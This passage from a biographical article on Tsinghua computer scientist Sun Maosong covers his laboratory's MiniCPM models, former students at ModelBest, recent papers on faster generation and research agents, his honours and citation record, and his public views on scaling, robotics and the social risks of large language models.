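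The team trained the chat version with DPO, mainly on UltraFeedback. They added private preference data for code and mathematics, where Cui and colleagues had found their own model weak. The chat version beat Zephyr-7B, a larger chat model, on a test of conversation.

Sun was the last author and one of three corresponding authors. The contributions note lists him among five people who provided resources, which suggests he acted more as head of the laboratory than as someone working on the models daily.

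### Liu Zhiyuan, ModelBest and Tang Jie

Twelve of MiniCPM's 25 authors worked at ModelBest (面壁智能), a company that Liu Zhiyuan co-founded. Liu entered Tsinghua as an undergraduate in 2002. According to *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉*, a July 2026 column on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, he had unremarkable grades and no real research experience, but Sun saw his persistence and took him on as a graduate student. Liu stayed on after his doctorate and was still an associate professor at Tsinghua when the column appeared.

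Others made a similar move, including Zeng Guoyang, who tested CPM at Tsinghua in 2020 and helped prepare the data for CPM-2. By 2024 he was at ModelBest, which releases models with OpenBMB, an open-source community that also hosts code from THUNLP's research.

ModelBest has continued the MiniCPM line with three releases in the autumn and winter of 2026:

- MiniCPM5-2B, from September, can call other software, search for information and write code, according to 钛媒体's *面壁智能开源MiniCPM5-2B*.
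- MiniCPM-V 4.7, from October, handles images as well as text. The larger of its two versions has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, so it needs about 3 gigabytes of memory and runs on an iPad Pro, as 每日经济新闻, a business newspaper, reported.
- The model of 4 December scored 123 out of 126 in an AI test based on the 2026 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, according to 新浪科技's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026). DoNews' *面壁智能开源端侧智能体基座MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B* (2026) gives its name as MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B.

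These are company products, so they are better evidence of what Sun's former students went on to do than of his own research.

The July column also counts Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, among Sun's protégés, but it gives no source for this and names Sun as supervisor only for Liu. Tang began his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2002. Sun and Tang are both on CPM's list of advisers, which shows only that they were colleagues by 2020. It is unclear whether Sun ever supervised Tang, though Tang's own biography could settle the question.

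### Faster models and research agents

Sun was the last-named author of at least 11 long papers at the 2025 ACL meeting, so one can infer little about how much he contributed to any one of them from his place in the author list. Many of the papers are about making language models more efficient or able to act as agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

*FR-Spec* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) speeds up text generation by large language models, which normally produce one token at a time. It builds on speculative sampling, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The draft model may have only a single layer, but for every guess it still has to score the entire vocabulary, which is 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. *FR-Spec* limits the draft model to the most frequent tokens, which reduces the computation for this scoring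 by 75%. The large model still checks every guess against the full vocabulary, so rare words remain possible and the quality of the text does not change. The method was modestly faster than EAGLE-2, the best earlier one, running on average 1.12 times as fast.

*AgentCPM-Report* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that researches a subject and writes a long report on it. The system alternates between drafting the report and deepening it, instead of finishing all the research before writing. Li Yishan and Chen Wentong led the project, and the paper lists both Sun and Liu as contributors and advisers.

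## Institute post, academic honours and public statements, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Sun became executive vice dean of Tsinghua's new Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university opened the institute that June to study the theory of AI and to collaborate with other disciplines and companies. Its first dean was Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China. The institute is separate from Tsinghua's College of AI, which the university set up in 2024.

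An executive vice dean (常务副院长) at a Chinese university ranks just below the dean and usually runs the institute day to day. Academia Europaea lists Sun's title and the year he took the post but none of his duties, so it is hard to tell how much he shaped the institute's research. He kept his chair in the computer science department. In the same year he became head of the committee that evaluates academic degrees in all of Tsinghua's computing subjects.

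### Present roles

Sun is probably still the institute's executive vice dean. *你越深刻，就越有可能跑赢AI*, a June 2026 report in Science and Technology Daily, gives him that title. LabIndex lists the post under "Formerly", but that list also includes his degrees and gives no end date for the post. The LabIndex profile has no date or named author, so the newspaper is better evidence. The July 2026 column on 钛媒体 calls him only a Tsinghua professor, which would be true whether or not he still held the post.

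It is less certain whether he still holds his other posts. Academia Europaea marks seven of them as "present", but its biography of him dates from August 2020, and the list may too. Pandaily's *Chinese Natural Language Processing Scholar Sun Maosong Selected as ACL Fellow 2022* confirms that he still held three of them in 2022: the institute post, the chair of the degree committee and the deputy directorship of the education ministry's online education centre. His posts at Tsinghua's own online education centre, the engineering laboratory for online learning and the joint search centre in Singapore may have ended at any time since 2020.

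### Academic honours

Academia Europaea elected Sun to its informatics section in 2020 as a foreign member, a category for scholars based outside Europe. The academy was founded in 1988 and chooses its members mainly from European national academies, according to *Prof. Guo Minyi Elected Member of Academia Europaea 2020* (2020), Shanghai Jiao Tong University's announcement about one of its own professors. The academy elected 361 people that year. Its entry for Sun includes a biography but does not explain why he was chosen.

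Pandaily calls Academia Europaea the "European Academy of Sciences", which is the name of a different organisation. This is probably a translation mistake, since Academia Europaea's usual Chinese name, 欧洲科学院, literally means "European academy of sciences".

According to an anonymous LabIndex profile, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, the national learned society for the field, made Sun a fellow in 2021. Fellowship is a senior grade for members with a distinguished record. The profile doesn't include a reason for the award and is weak evidence for the date.

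In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics made him an ACL Fellow, the honour closest to his own research. The association created the title in 2011 to recognise research and service to the field. Candidates must have been members for three of the previous five years and need a nomination from a current member. Since the first year, the association has named at most ten fellows a year.

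Sun was one of eight people selected in 2022, alongside Yejin Choi, Marti Hearst, Hinrich Schütze and others. Pandaily reports that he was chosen for his contributions to NLP in China and his long service to the development of computational linguistics there. It also describes him as the only Chinese scholar chosen that year and the tenth overall. By this account, the honour recognises his work building a research community as well as his own papers.

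Academia Europaea also lists four earlier awards, two of them explicitly for online teaching:

| Year | Award | Awarding body | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | National Outstanding Practitioner Award | State Commission of Language Affairs | None given |
| 2016 | National Excellent Scientific and Technological Practitioner Award | China Association for Science and Technology | None given |
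| 2016 | Learning Star of Capital Citizens Award | Beijing Municipal Government | Developing online courses in China |
| 2019 | Tsinghua University Education Award, top level | Tsinghua University | Developing XuetangX and promoting its use |

The 2007 award was presumably for work on the Chinese language, given the commission's role. Around October 2018 THUNLP also reported that Sun had won Tsinghua's "good teacher and helpful friend" (良师益友) award, an honour for supervisors. The headline called him a man of letters as well as a computer scientist.

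### Citation totals

The laboratory's report listed about 6,700 citations for Sun on Google Scholar. By August 2020 his biography listed more than 11,000 and an h-index of 47, meaning that 47 of his papers had at least 47 citations each. A LabIndex profile online in June 2026 lists about 70,800. LabIndex does not name its source, so the comparison is only approximate, but differences in counting methods alone cannot explain a more than sixfold rise in about six years.

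Much of that rise probably reflects the growth of the laboratory and of research on language models. Citations count in full for every author, so if a paper with 12 authors receives 1,000 citations, each author's total rises by 1,000, regardless of who had the idea or did the experiments. The head of a large laboratory whose name appears on most of its papers therefore accumulates citations from many people's work. Sun's total is a fair measure of how widely other researchers use the work he has led or supported, but a poor measure of what he contributed himself. The early papers on segmentation, with two or three authors each, are more informative about his own contribution.

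### Language and action

In a talk that Science and Technology Daily reported on 18 June 2026, Sun said that nothing like the present situation had existed since Pangu, the giant of a Chinese creation myth, separated heaven and earth. His reason was that large language models can now generate language very well and understand open-ended language fairly well, which only humans could do before.

This is a big change from 2014, when he thought automatic analysis of Chinese grammar and meaning was barely adequate. He still praised generation more than understanding. The report's headline, which translates as "the deeper you are, the more likely you are to outrun AI", is also a quotation, but the newspaper's summary does not attribute it to Sun.

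At MEET2026, an industry conference apparently held in late 2025, he had explained what he thought machines still lacked. In *Tsinghua's Sun Maosong*, Sharma mixes an edited English text of the talk with her own advice to companies, so her account is more reliable for his line of argument than for his exact wording.

Sun thought machines had in effect passed the Turing test in language. He estimated that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions whose answers are not online, top human experts would score perhaps 5 points and the best models 30 or 40. He expected that within a few years machines would be able to pass any exam with standard answers.

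But he also cited Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who held that a machine becomes intelligent only by acting in the real world and correcting itself from the results. Sun distinguished speech, knowledge and action, and said models were excellent at speech. He guessed that they had 70% to 80% of the knowledge they needed, though it was unsystematic and they were unaware of its limits. He considered action much harder, and said that joining it to knowledge would take major advances in AI theory.

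Sun reasoned that predicting the next token works for text because language is a single sequence of distinct units with fairly clear meanings. "Apple" is usually either the fruit or the company, and the surrounding words show which. An image has no such units. A small black square might be part of a coat, the corner of a desk or an icon on a screen, and it might not even belong to a single object. Video adds time, and a robot has to deal with three dimensions of space as well as time. He doubted that predicting the next token could handle this, and he saw no clear route to a general "world model", an internal representation of how the physical world behaves.

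He concluded that humanoid robots would not be able to carry out fairly complex tasks on their own in open surroundings within five years, giving the example of looking after an elderly person at home. He thought simple tasks in limited settings were feasible, and that the robots for those need not look human.

The forecast runs to about 2030, so it is too early to judge. It also fits awkwardly with what Sun said in the same talk about emergence, the sudden appearance of abilities that smaller models lack. He called it the most fascinating feature of large models and said that nobody can predict when it will happen. He accepted that another such jump might give robots more freedom in open settings. If jumps are unpredictable, it is hard to be confident that none will come within five years.

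### Scaling and China's strategy

The same uncertainty shaped Sun's advice on investment. Developers rely on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as they get more parameters, data and computing power. Sun expected every information system to reach a point where further growth brings little benefit, unless new abilities emerge and lift it past that point. A company therefore risks missing the next jump if it stops investing, or wasting a lot of money if it continues.

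To show the stakes, he cited figures from the French newspaper *Les Echos*. OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and planned to have 250 by 2033, at a cost of up to $10 trillion, excluding electricity. He pointed out that an average nuclear reactor produces less than 1 gigawatt, so this would take the output of some 250 reactors.

He proposed that China divide the work, borrowing a classical maxim about embracing the broad and mastering the detailed. He said a few Chinese teams with exceptional resources should follow the international frontier and test the limits of scaling, while most companies should apply existing models, including China's open ones, to particular industries. He did not think applying existing models was the easy option, because an off-the-shelf model may not work well and some industries may need new algorithms.

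Sun had been less positive about China's position two years earlier. In *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says*, an interview with Jin (2023), he said that ChatGPT had widened the gap between China and the rest of the world, and that six months of catching up had narrowed it somewhat but brought no qualitative change. He thought progress in China and abroad ultimately depended on breakthroughs in basic science. By the MEET2026 talk he considered the gap in language models small, but he still wanted new theory, now mainly for machines that act in the physical world.

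Research from his own group offers some support for the view that a model's ability depends on more than its size. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, describes a study that Sun led with Liu Zhiyuan and Han Xu. They measured "capability density", roughly a model's ability relative to its number of parameters. Among open models released between February 2023 and April 2025, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model released a year later would need only about a tenth of the parameters to perform equally well. This would help companies that cannot afford the largest models, but the trend may not continue.

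### Risks, ethics and alignment

*The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2024 journal article by Chen Huimin, Liu Zhiyuan and Sun, discusses risk at greater length. Chen, of Tsinghua's journalism school, chose the topic and wrote the text. Liu and Sun helped plan the argument, gave advice and revised it. The article is therefore better evidence of views Sun was willing to put his name to than of his own words. The three submitted it in August 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

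They saw four problems:

- **Information pollution.** Models make factual errors, especially in specialised fields such as law and medicine, and users can still coax them into harmful answers. As false text becomes cheaper and more convincing, it will be harder to control.
- **Social power.** Repetitive work will shrink, while the people and organisations with computing power and data gain most. Without intervention, control could end up with a few institutions at home and a few superpowers internationally.
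- **Ethics and law.** It is unclear how rules on copyright, privacy, academic honesty and liability apply to text that a machine has written.
- **Ideological security.** Models absorb political bias from their data. Most leading ones were American and learned mainly from English, and the article cites research that found factual and political errors about China in their output. Hostile governments could also use them for propaganda.

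For the second problem, Chen and colleagues relied on an OpenAI estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. These exposure figures do not show how many people would lose their jobs.

The fourth problem reflects the concerns of the Chinese state, and Chen and colleagues treat the same technology differently when China uses it. They list monitoring public opinion and producing material that strengthens China's voice abroad as opportunities. They object to foreign campaigns because these could spread falsehoods, but they do not discuss how to keep a domestic system from doing the same.

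They regarded bans on ChatGPT as a temporary reaction by institutions that could not yet assess the risks. In the long run they wanted to guide the technology rather than block it. They recommended that engineers work with specialists in ethics and law on rules for developers and users. They said developers should build ethical limits into their models, test the models for ethical and ideological risks, and defend them against attacks. They also wanted schools and employers to teach critical thinking, creativity and complex problem-solving, which they expected to complement the machines.

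The article's discussion of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend, mainly explains OpenAI's method. Training on instructions teaches a model to do what a user asks, but it cannot reliably remove the prejudice and malice the model picked up from its original text. OpenAI therefore trained its model further on preference data like UltraFeedback's, except that people rated the answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Chen and colleagues thought this had made models more reliable and useful, but they still considered reliability a difficult problem. They noted that OpenAI had spent six months on GPT-4's safety and reliability after training it.

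The article recommends human feedback as a safeguard, yet also lists it as one way ideological bias enters a model. Raters can only pass on their own judgement of what is harmless or honest, so someone has to decide whose judgement counts. The article does not propose a way to make that decision.

The article also contains no view on whether AI systems might escape human control, and the four main points of Sun's MEET2026 talk do not cover that question either. In the article, Chen and colleagues did want China to speed up its work on basic language models and soon have a model of ChatGPT's standard under Chinese control.
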